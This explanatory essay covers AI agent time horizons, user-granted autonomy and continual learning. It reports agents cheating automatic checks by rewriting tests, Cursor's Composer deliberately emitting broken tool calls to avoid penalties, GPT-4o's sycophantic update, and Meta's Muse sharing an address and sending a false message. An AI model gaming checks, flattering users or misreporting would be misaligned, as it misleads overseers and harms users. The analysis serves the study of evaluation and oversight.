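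METR describes a bias in the opposite direction. Its contractors see each task for the first time, so they probably need longer than a professional who already knows the project. A "two-hour task" is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours, and it might take an established employee much less time.

The doubling time changed much less, by under 10 percent in every version of the reanalysis. An error that doubles all the human times doubles all the horizons and leaves their rate of growth unchanged. An error that grows with task length, however, would affect that rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, for instance, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the measured growth would be too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. The evidence that horizons are growing quickly is therefore stronger than the evidence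 for any particular horizon length.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs and have clearer tests of success. Witkin lists other differences that METR acknowledged in its original study: no task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. In later work, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

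OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46 percent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. A model with the hypothetical 16-hour horizon above would complete about 84 percent of three-hour tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

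Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about both the current length of tasks and the speed of growth. OpenAI's percentages support the point about length but are mixed on speed. In March 2026 the success rates were 23 percent on the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13 percent on the longer ones. A logistic curve fitted to the two success rates for each month, using the middle of each range of task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. It therefore doubled roughly every five months, which is close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon on the same curves barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16, which agrees with Naam's finding of slow progress at that success rate. These estimates are crude because each curve is fitted to only two points,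 and the 80% horizons are far below the range of tasks that OpenAI reported.

The gap is widest where the work calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems for its November update, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

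Training is one likely cause, because reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics. Software can also check the answers to METR's main tasks. An agent working alone on a less defined problem has to decide for itself what a good result is, and a horizon measured on checkable tasks gives little information about that skill.

### Runs that cheat the checker

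Agents can also pass automatic checks without doing the work. An agent told to make a program pass its tests could rewrite the tests, or write code that returns the expected answers without calculating them. Researchers call this reward hacking. Models can learn it in training, because a system that rewards every passing result also rewards those obtained by cheating.

METR looks for runs in which the model cheated before it publishes a horizon. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for more by hand, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. The published horizon therefore depends on how much cheating the reviewers catch. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours. In the invented example, the model succeeds on half of its 16-hour tasks. If reviewers rejected 16 percent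 of those successes, the success rate would fall to 42 percent, and with the same slope the 50% horizon would fall from 16 hours to less than 12.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of reward hacking in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of cases. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent. These rates come from scenarios Gray Swan chose, so they don't mean that Grok cheats on half of its ordinary work. But with differences this large, an evaluator who skipped the review for cheating could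 rank a model too high because it cheats more.

Gray Swan argues that even the low rates are too high, because agents get many opportunities to cheat each day. If an agent had a 0.8 percent chance of cheating at each opportunity, independently of the others, it would have about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1 percent, it would almost certainly cheat at least once.

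Cheating is harder to notice when an agent works alone. An engineer who approves each edit can see the agent change a test file, but one who returns after ten hours may see only that all the tests pass. If the agent had failed without cheating, the engineer would at least know that the work was unfinished.

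## How much independence users give AI agents

METR lets agents act freely in its tests, but in ordinary use people decide how long an agent may run and which actions need their approval. Most large-scale records of those decisions belong to the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic published an analysis of its records in February 2026, and OpenAI did the same in June.

### Anthropic's usage records

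Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two datasets. The first consists of complete Claude Code sessions, which show how long the agent worked, whether the user had switched off approvals and who ended each turn. However, people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming. The second comes from Anthropic's public API, through which outside companies build products on its models. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so the researchers studied a random sample of 998,481 tool calls individually.

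The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people went back from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

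Turn length is a rough measure of independence. A faster model, or an agent that splits the work among several sub-agents, finishes the same job in a shorter turn. A 45-second turn may also just mean that the user asked for something small.

For the API sample, Claude read each tool call, along with the instructions and conversation before it, and scored the call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. A low autonomy score meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one that it appeared to be operating independently. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 that it could cause substantial harm. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. They didn't define each level of the scales, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them.

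Automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working properly had one of the highest autonomy scores, 8.0. These checks run without anyone asking for them at the time, but they may involve hardly any choices, like a script that copies a database every night, so a high autonomy score doesn't mean that the agent made difficult decisions alone.

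A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the tool calls. About 80 percent came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8 percent of the actions looked irreversible. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. When the researchers checked Claude's ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words without that person steering the agent, for example when the agent is moderating a user's message. On the other hand, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

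The sample also gives more weight to long jobs. A coding agent that makes 200 edits is 200 times as likely to appear in it as an agent that finishes its job with one call, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. Several of the riskiest groups, such as agents hiding code that steals passwords for other services, were probably security tests. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place. The 73 percent figure therefore covers actions by one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and the share of agents with a human supervisor could be quite different.

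### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full auto-approval in about 20 percent of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about 10 sessions.

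These trends are compatible because approving and interrupting are alternative ways to supervise an agent, and an interruption doesn't simply show a lack of trust. Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder that an engineer still needs. An engineer who approves every action can refuse, and has no reason to interrupt. One who has turned on auto-approval has to notice the deletion and stop it, perhaps after some files have gone. People who give up approvals will therefore interrupt more often, provided they are watching.

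Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring but notes other possible causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Some of the increase in auto-approval may come from users changing a default setting to match their preferences as they learn the product. The trend may also reflect differences between users more than learning. The analysis includes only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

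An interruption rate also doesn't measure how closely users watched the rest of the work. A typical session has about four turns. If each turn had an independent 9 percent chance of an interruption, about 31 percent of sessions would contain at least one. In the other 69 percent, the user might have followed every step and found nothing wrong, or might not have been watching at all.

In the API data, people were less involved in harder tasks. They appeared to have some part in 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each action becomes impractical when a job requires hundreds of them, so people supervise individual actions less in jobs that leave more decisions to the agent.

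### How often the agent stops to ask

An agent can also limit its own independence by stopping to ask a question. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 35 percent of stops. It stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21 percent, and to get approval before acting in 11 percent. People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or corrections, in 32 percent of interruptions. In another 17 percent, they interrupted because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

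Anthropic concludes that Claude can to some extent recognise when it is uncertain. The increase in questions with complexity supports this but doesn't show that Claude asked them at the right moments. Product features that make the agent present a plan before starting work may also have raised the number of questions. The interruptions suggest that Claude sometimes asks too little, since users who interrupt to add missing context might have supplied it earlier if asked.

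### Which decisions people keep

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured independence by who made the decisions instead of by minutes. It covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as the user's or Claude's. The study separated planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

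On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. In Castelfranchi's terms, they gave the agent much executive autonomy but chose most of the goals themselves. Claude took about 16 actions per user message when it made over 80 percent of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80 percent of the execution decisions.

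The agent also did more by itself for people who knew the subject. It took about five actions per message from a novice and about 12 per message from an expert. The expertise rating applied to the specific task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a program for checking accounts had to follow. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's occupation. An agent's independence in practice therefore depends partly on how well its user can describe the job.

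The study excluded non-interactive sessions, which run without the usual exchange of messages with a person, for example when another program starts the agent. Anthropic says these sessions make up a substantial share of activity. People probably make a smaller share of the decisions in them, so the 70 and 20 percent figures likely overstate human control of Claude Code as a whole.

### Bigger requests and more agents at once

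Codex users are asking for larger pieces of work, according to OpenAI's data. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that individual users gave to Codex. The share of active users who requested at least one task of eight hours or more in a month rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May 2026. For tasks of at least an hour, the share rose from 35.4 to 70.2 percent.

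The figures count any user who made at least one large request in a month, whether or not Codex succeeded. They still show a change in behaviour that would not be visible in the median Claude Code turn. Large requests also tend to come at the start of a conversation. The first turn was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour, which suggests that people hand over the main job first and then ask for corrections.

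OpenAI's staff were the heaviest users. On June 11, 2026, the median employee using Codex had agents working for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, roughly equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Daily totals were much lower outside the company. About two thirds of outside users never had two agents working at the same time during the week studied, compared with 10.7 percent of OpenAI's employees.

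These totals measure how much work people delegate, but they are weak evidence of how long each agent works without direction. An employee could reach 71 hours with a few very long turns or hundreds of short ones. OpenAI's staff also have no usage limits, and the company trains them to use Codex. The Next Web points out that the paper has no data on whether the shift to agents improved the quality of the work.

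### Agents that companies build for themselves

Many organisations build their own agents, so they set the limits on the agents' independence when they write the harness. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems that were in regular use or on trial with real users. All questions were optional, so each result is based on fewer than 86 answers.

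Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agents took before a person stepped in, 68 percent gave a limit of ten or fewer, and 47 percent gave fewer than five. Among the 31 who described how they evaluated their agents, 74 percent had people check the results and 52 percent used a language model as a judge. In the interviews, 14 of the 20 teams used models exactly as the developer supplied them. Several teams avoided further training because they would have to repeat it whenever they moved to a newer model.

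Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It completes each stage by itself but can't change the order. Another agent investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers, but can't alter the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed environment with rigorous automatic tests.

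The teams said they deliberately restricted their agents because consistent, correct behaviour was hard to achieve. Coding agents are easier to check because software can often test their output within minutes. The insurance agent's mistakes may appear only when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money. Pan and colleagues suggest that this difficulty may explain why so many teams rely on human checking.

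The sample probably leans towards the researchers' professional contacts, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The answers are more than a year old, and the best models have become far more capable since. Developers may have relaxed the ten-step limits, or kept them because a business process still needs someone to sign off.

### Agents that start work unprompted

Until 2026, most people used agents that waited for a request. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both released that September, are personal agents that can also look for useful tasks to do. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* cites an estimate of 2.8 million downloads for Muse in its first two weeks. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The tester's Dot found the omission, prepared an invoice and sent it after the tester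 approved.

OpenAI gives Dots more freedom to start work than to act on what they find. According to the help pages quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a Dot can read the sources its user has connected and save private notes without being asked. The tools it uses for this can't send messages, change content in connected apps or control a browser or computer, and the user can't lift these limits. For other work, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* explains that users can write rules for what a Dot may do alone, what needs approval and what is forbidden. Users must always do some sensitive jobs themselves, such as changing a password. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval.

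Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes similar rules, except that users can give Muse standing permission for many actions. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* adds that Muse can do some "low-risk" tasks without any approval.

| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted work | Reads connected sources and saves notes | Reviews connected email and reports anything important |
| Purchases | Need approval in ChatGPT's Wallet | Need approval every time |
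| Other actions | User can allow them, require approval or block them | User can approve each one or give standing permission for a chosen period |
| Automatic check | Covers actions that could affect accounts or share information | A separate security agent compares actions with the user's permissions |
| What the agent remembers | User can't delete individual memories | User can see and edit memories |

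The row on memory matters because a read-only search can still affect later actions. A Dot may save a mistaken note while nobody is directing it and use that note weeks later in a job the user has authorised. The ordinary rules would still apply to that job, but a person asked to approve an email may not know which note it came from. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that in December OpenAI was adding a way to see what a Dot is doing and stop its tasks. Users have to delete the whole Dot to clear what it has retained.

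Standing permission can cover more than a user expects. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let the AI assistant Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m., when Robb was out, and then received an automatic message saying, "Yep, I'm here!" According to an Associated Press story summarised in Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, Robb had chosen "always allow" when connecting Muse to Marketplace, but thought it would still ask before accepting offers or sharing personal details.

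Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes the problem as a gap between permitting a task and approving each action. Robb had agreed to the negotiation, and Muse treated the address and the pickup as part of it. The message was a different kind of failure because it was false, regardless of what Robb had permitted. In another sale, Muse proposed a price $100 below Robb's minimum, which Meta acknowledged was an error. Approving each message would have given Robb a chance to catch all of these mistakes, but he would have had to do much of the negotiating himself.

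Meta's statement doesn't specify how many users grant standing permission or how often they refuse a request, so we can't compare Muse's users with those of Claude Code, where at least the auto-approval rate is known.

### Whether models could handle more autonomy

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It cites three pieces of evidence. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The longest turns grew steadily, but one would expect jumps at each model release if new models were the cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

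The comparison with METR's time horizon is the weakest of these, because it sets five hours of a person's working time against 42 minutes of an agent's. Agents usually work several times faster than people. An agent working seven times as fast would finish a task of that length in about 41 minutes, so the longest turns would already match the horizon.

Measuring the horizon at a 50 percent success rate also makes the gap look larger. At 80 percent, the horizon was only 27 minutes, which the same agent would get through in about four minutes. Users who need reliable work therefore have good reason to keep most turns short. Many users may have had small requests, so the 45-second median isn't evidence that they are holding the agent back. Anthropic warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable, but concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models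 can handle.

The steady growth in turn length is better evidence that something besides new models contributed. Users may have learned to trust the agent with bigger jobs. But Anthropic also improved the product throughout the period, and a better harness makes the whole system more capable. The curve is also a seven-day average over a changing population of users, so a jump from a new model would look gradual if people took a few weeks to adopt it. The fall after mid-January supports part of Anthropic's case, because the models had not become less capable. It shows that the length of the longest turns depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what.

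The figures from Anthropic's staff show that less intervention and better results can go together, but not which caused which. If the agent improved during those months, people would have had less to correct, and autonomy would have risen along with capability. There would be an overhang only if the agent could have done just as well with less supervision than it was getting at the time.

The argument also depends on what "handling" autonomy means. METR tests whether an agent finishes a task in an environment where mistakes have no real consequences. A user who leaves an agent alone also needs it to stay within its instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope ...", according to an executive quoted in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Muse negotiated a sale well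 enough to bring a buyer to the door, but Robb still cut back its access afterwards.

Usage at OpenAI supports the overhang argument more strongly than the time horizon does. OpenAI's staff run far more agents, for far longer, than outside users do. Johnston and colleagues reason that if capability alone determined how people used a model, usage would be similar wherever that model was available. The difference is good evidence that many people delegate less than the technology permits. Some have good reasons, such as confidential files, work that is hard to check or limited budgets.

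A direct test would give the same model and tasks to two randomly chosen groups of users. One group would approve every action and the other only the consequential ones, and the test would compare the groups' finished work and the damage the agents caused. Neither company's study included such an experiment. Both companies earn money when people use agents more, so the damage would need to be counted as carefully as the finished work.

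## How a released system can learn, and who directs it

An agent can work for hours without asking for approval and be no better at the same job the next day. To improve, it has to keep something from its experience. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for improving over a series of tasks while keeping earlier abilities. The table lists five ways a released system can learn, though what it learns in the first way lasts only until the session ends.

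| Route | What changes | How long it lasts | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The context only | Until the session ends or compaction removes it | The user or the agent |
| Written memory | Persistent state | Until someone edits or deletes it | The user, a rule in the harness or the agent |
| Saved skills and code | Persistent state | Until someone edits or replaces them | The user, a developer or the agent |
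| Periodic retraining | Parameters, for all users | Until the next version | The company |
| Parameter updates during use | Parameters, or a small added set of them | Until later training overwrites them | A procedure that engineers set up |

### Learning without changing the parameters

In-context learning is the quickest route, because a model can use a correction in its next answer. It also preserves far more detail than training does. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* compares the two for Llama 3 70B. When the model reads text in its context, the software stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token. In training, the model read 15 trillion tokens and had only its 70 billion parameters to store them in, which comes to about 0.075 bits per token, or about 35 million times less.

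At 320 kilobytes per token, storing that detail for one conversation of a million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model itself. Newer designs compress these results, but the storage still costs money, and the software discards all of them when the session ends.

Written memory lasts longer. In 2020, Meta researchers introduced retrieval-augmented generation, the general technique of retrieving stored text for a model, and Transformer notes that chatbots now use it whenever they search the web. Retrieval can go wrong if the harness fails to find a note or if the model gives too much weight to an irrelevant one. *When Memories Get Good* reports that earlier models often brought up notes where they didn't belong. In the author's experience, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, still did this with an irrelevant note that Claude ignored. A better model can therefore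 get more out of the same notes.

A saved skill is a procedure the agent can reuse, stored as written instructions or as a program. For example, an agent that has worked out how to convert a client's invoices into the right format can save a script and run it the next month. The script will do the same thing each time, including any mistake in it. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, researchers began building agents that collect skills like this in 2023. Some later systems store whole past cases and adjust the rule for choosing which one to reuse, so the choice can improve with practice while the language model stays fixed.

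### Retraining on what users do

A company can also train a model on records of its use. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between its launch in May 2024 and the following spring, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, staff trained the model further, often testing many small adjustments separately before combining them. The company decides how to score the model's answers and when to release each update.

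Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains much more often. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has plenty of evidence about which suggestions people accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the scoring with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected score for making a suggestion is

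0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is above zero only if the chance that the user accepts it is more than 25 percent, so training teaches the model to make no suggestion when the chance is lower. The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If programmers gave both models the same number of opportunities, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

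The training method works properly only on data from the current version of the model, because an older version would have made different suggestions. Cursor therefore needs to release each version quickly and collect responses to it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar cycle for Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent. As often as every five hours, Cursor can turn billions of tokens of users' work into scores, adjust all the model's parameters, test the new version and release it if the results are good. In a trial on users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't specify how many rounds of training produced them.

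Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. At first, Cursor discarded any record that contained an invalid tool call. Composer began deliberately producing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded record couldn't lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the scoring.

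The extra questions also matter for measuring autonomy. Anthropic takes Claude's questions as partial evidence that Claude can recognise its own uncertainty, but Composer's case suggests that an agent may also ask more often because training made asking a safe choice.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Its training had included a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

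The checks before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's trials partly rely on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please people. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Late on Sunday, April 27, staff changed the model's written instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

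OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings did by themselves. But they were probably a riskier signal than the one Cursor uses, because a thumbs-up records only whether someone liked an answer. Cursor tracks what programmers do with an edit, and flattery won't make them keep code that doesn't work.

### Why new training can erase old abilities

Cursor tests each version of Composer because training can make a model worse in unexpected ways. The best-known danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on one task after another can overwrite what it has already learned. *Continual Learning Exam* traces this finding to work in 1989.

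*A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains that training on a new task moves the parameters wherever the new loss is lower, with nothing to keep the old loss low. A model with just two parameters, a and b, is enough to show this. Suppose its losses on two tasks are

old loss = (a + b − 2)²

new loss = (a − 3)²

The model starts with a = 1 and b = 1, which is perfect for the old task. Training on the new task alone raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1, because b has no effect on the new loss. This brings the new loss to zero but raises the old loss from 0 to 4. The model could have done both tasks perfectly with a = 3 and b = −1, but it forgot the old task because nothing in the training helped preserve its performance on that task.

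If the developer had trained on both losses together, the parameters would have settled at 3 and −1. Companies do something similar when they mix old material with the new, but they need to keep the old material and use computing power to train on it again. They can also freeze the original parameters and train a small added set, a popular technique called low-rank adaptation. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. The notes work for small changes, but no reasonable number of them would turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

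Both remedies reflect the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which a system must change enough to learn but stay stable enough to remember. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind a training method called continual backprop. But the publication Transformer reported in January 2026 that the models in continual-learning experiments were far smaller than commercial ones, and that there was some evidence of worse forgetting in larger language models.

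### Why it is hard to update a shared model live

Even a model that never forgot anything would have trouble learning from everyone at once. If one company wants its agent to write dates with the day first and another wants the month first, their corrections to a shared model will conflict. The model might also learn a confidential fact from one company's files and repeat it to the other's staff. Both problems are easier to avoid with notes, because each company can have its own store.

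Most users also produce too little data to train on. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay notes that products which learn from use, such as Cursor's Tab, have had to learn the same thing from millions of people. A human employee might learn a lot from a single work session, but the session rarely contains enough examples to improve a model's parameters with current methods.

Giving each user a separate copy of the model would stop their lessons from conflicting, but it would be expensive to run. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, explains that chips run a model efficiently only when they process many requests with the same weights at once. Patel estimates that the best number of simultaneous requests for the model DeepSeek V3 is over 2,400. Someone using a personal copy might get less than a hundredth of that efficiency, while a large company could have enough staff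 and agents to keep its own copy busy. Giving each user a small set of added parameters would be cheaper because users could still share the main model, but these sets can't hold large changes in skill.

Patel also worries that users could plant backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, and that the model would then spread them to everyone else. Testing also becomes harder, because many methods assume one fixed base model, as the conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes. Cursor can run automatic tests in each five-hour cycle, but an outside team that needed two weeks to examine Composer could finish dozens of versions behind.

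### Online Experiential Learning

In March 2026, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced Online Experiential Learning, which addresses two of these problems. Ordinary use rarely comes with a score, so the system learns from text alone, such as an error message. Its training method also limits forgetting.

In the first stage, the model reads records of its own past attempts one at a time, without being given the right answers. After each record, it adds general lessons to a list.

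In the second stage, training moves the original model's token probabilities towards those of a frozen copy that has the lessons in its context. Write x for the situation so far, k for the lessons and y for a response that the original has written. Training reduces the average of

(1/|y|) Σₜ D( p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁; θ) ‖ q(· | k, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

where p gives the original's probabilities, q gives the copy's, and |y| is the number of tokens in the response. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

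D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over the possible next tokens v. Suppose the original gives "left" and "right" a 50 percent chance each at one point in a game. The copy, which has a lesson about holes in the ice in its context, gives "right" 90 percent. The divergence is about 0.51. If training moves the original to 85 percent for "right", the divergence falls to about 0.01, and the original now usually avoids the hole without the lesson in its context.

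The original model is trained on responses it writes itself, so the training mostly corrects things it was already likely to write. When Dong and colleagues used the copy's responses instead, the model got steadily worse at a separate test of following instructions, whereas with its own responses it stayed close to its starting level.

They tested the system on two simple text games with the rules removed. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3×3 grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a 6×6 grid. After each move, the game describes what happened. The table shows the percentage of unseen maps that the models solved after one round.

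| Game and model | No lessons | Lessons in context | Lessons trained into the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 4 billion parameters | 7.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion parameters | 7.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |

Writing the lessons was essential. Putting raw records of past Sokoban games in context raised the score only to 10.9 percent, and training on them left it at 7.8 percent, almost where it began. A model's own lessons also worked better than another model's. On Frozen Lake, the smaller model reached only 22.7 percent after training on lessons from a larger one, perhaps because they described strategies it couldn't carry out. Further rounds raised scores again, and by the third round on Frozen Lake the responses were about 30 percent shorter than at the start.

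These experiments show that a model can learn from its own use without anyone scoring its work, but the conditions were far from those of an office. The models were small, each learned one game at a time, and after the round in the table they still failed on more than two thirds of the maps. No user gave them false or contradictory feedback. Each round of training also needed 1,280 or 6,400 sample games, while an agent in a small firm might see a particular kind of problem only a few times a year.

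The model also changes only between batches of games. Google's Titans design, by contrast, changes parameters as the model runs. Transformer describes a small memory module that adjusts its own weights when something surprising happens, alongside a frozen main model. DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* reports on another Google proposal, in which the model periodically stops taking input and "sleeps", moving what it has recently learned from short-term memory into newly added parameters. Both are research designs, not features of a released product.

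### Five tiers of self-direction

A system's parameters can change often without the system directing its own learning. Composer can change several times a day, but Cursor's staff choose the scores and the tests. An agent that writes itself a note changes no parameters, but it may decide on its own what to write. The five tiers in *Continual Learning Exam* describe who makes such decisions.

| Tier | Decision that passes to the system | What people still decide |
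|---|---|---|
| T1 | None | The tasks, and rules for what to learn from, when to update and what to keep |
| T2 | What to learn from, when to update, and how to check and revise what it has learned | The goals, within one family of tasks |
| T3 | How to adapt its way of learning to an unfamiliar field | The goals |
| T4 | How to investigate a research problem and check the findings | The research problem |
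| T5 | Which research problems to pursue, and in what order | No research goals |

The coding agent that found out its tests needed Redis would learn differently at each level. At T1, the harness might save a summary of every failed command, whether or not it was useful. At T2, the agent would decide to note the Redis requirement, and would delete the note when the project stopped using Redis. A T3 agent could move to the accounts department and work out what was worth remembering there, without an engineer writing new memory rules. If someone asked a T4 agent why the tests were slow, it would design experiments to find out. At T5, it might decide that the speed of the tests wasn't worth studying and choose a different problem.

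The paper places Codex and Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, at T1, with early signs of T2. People designed how these products store memories and skills, but the agents can choose some of what they keep and reuse. OpenAI's Dots seem to fit this description too, since they choose what to put in their private notes.

To qualify as T2, an agent must choose what to save and also use feedback to check and correct what it has learned. The placement of current products describes how they handle memory, not how well they learn.

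### Whether learning requires new parameters

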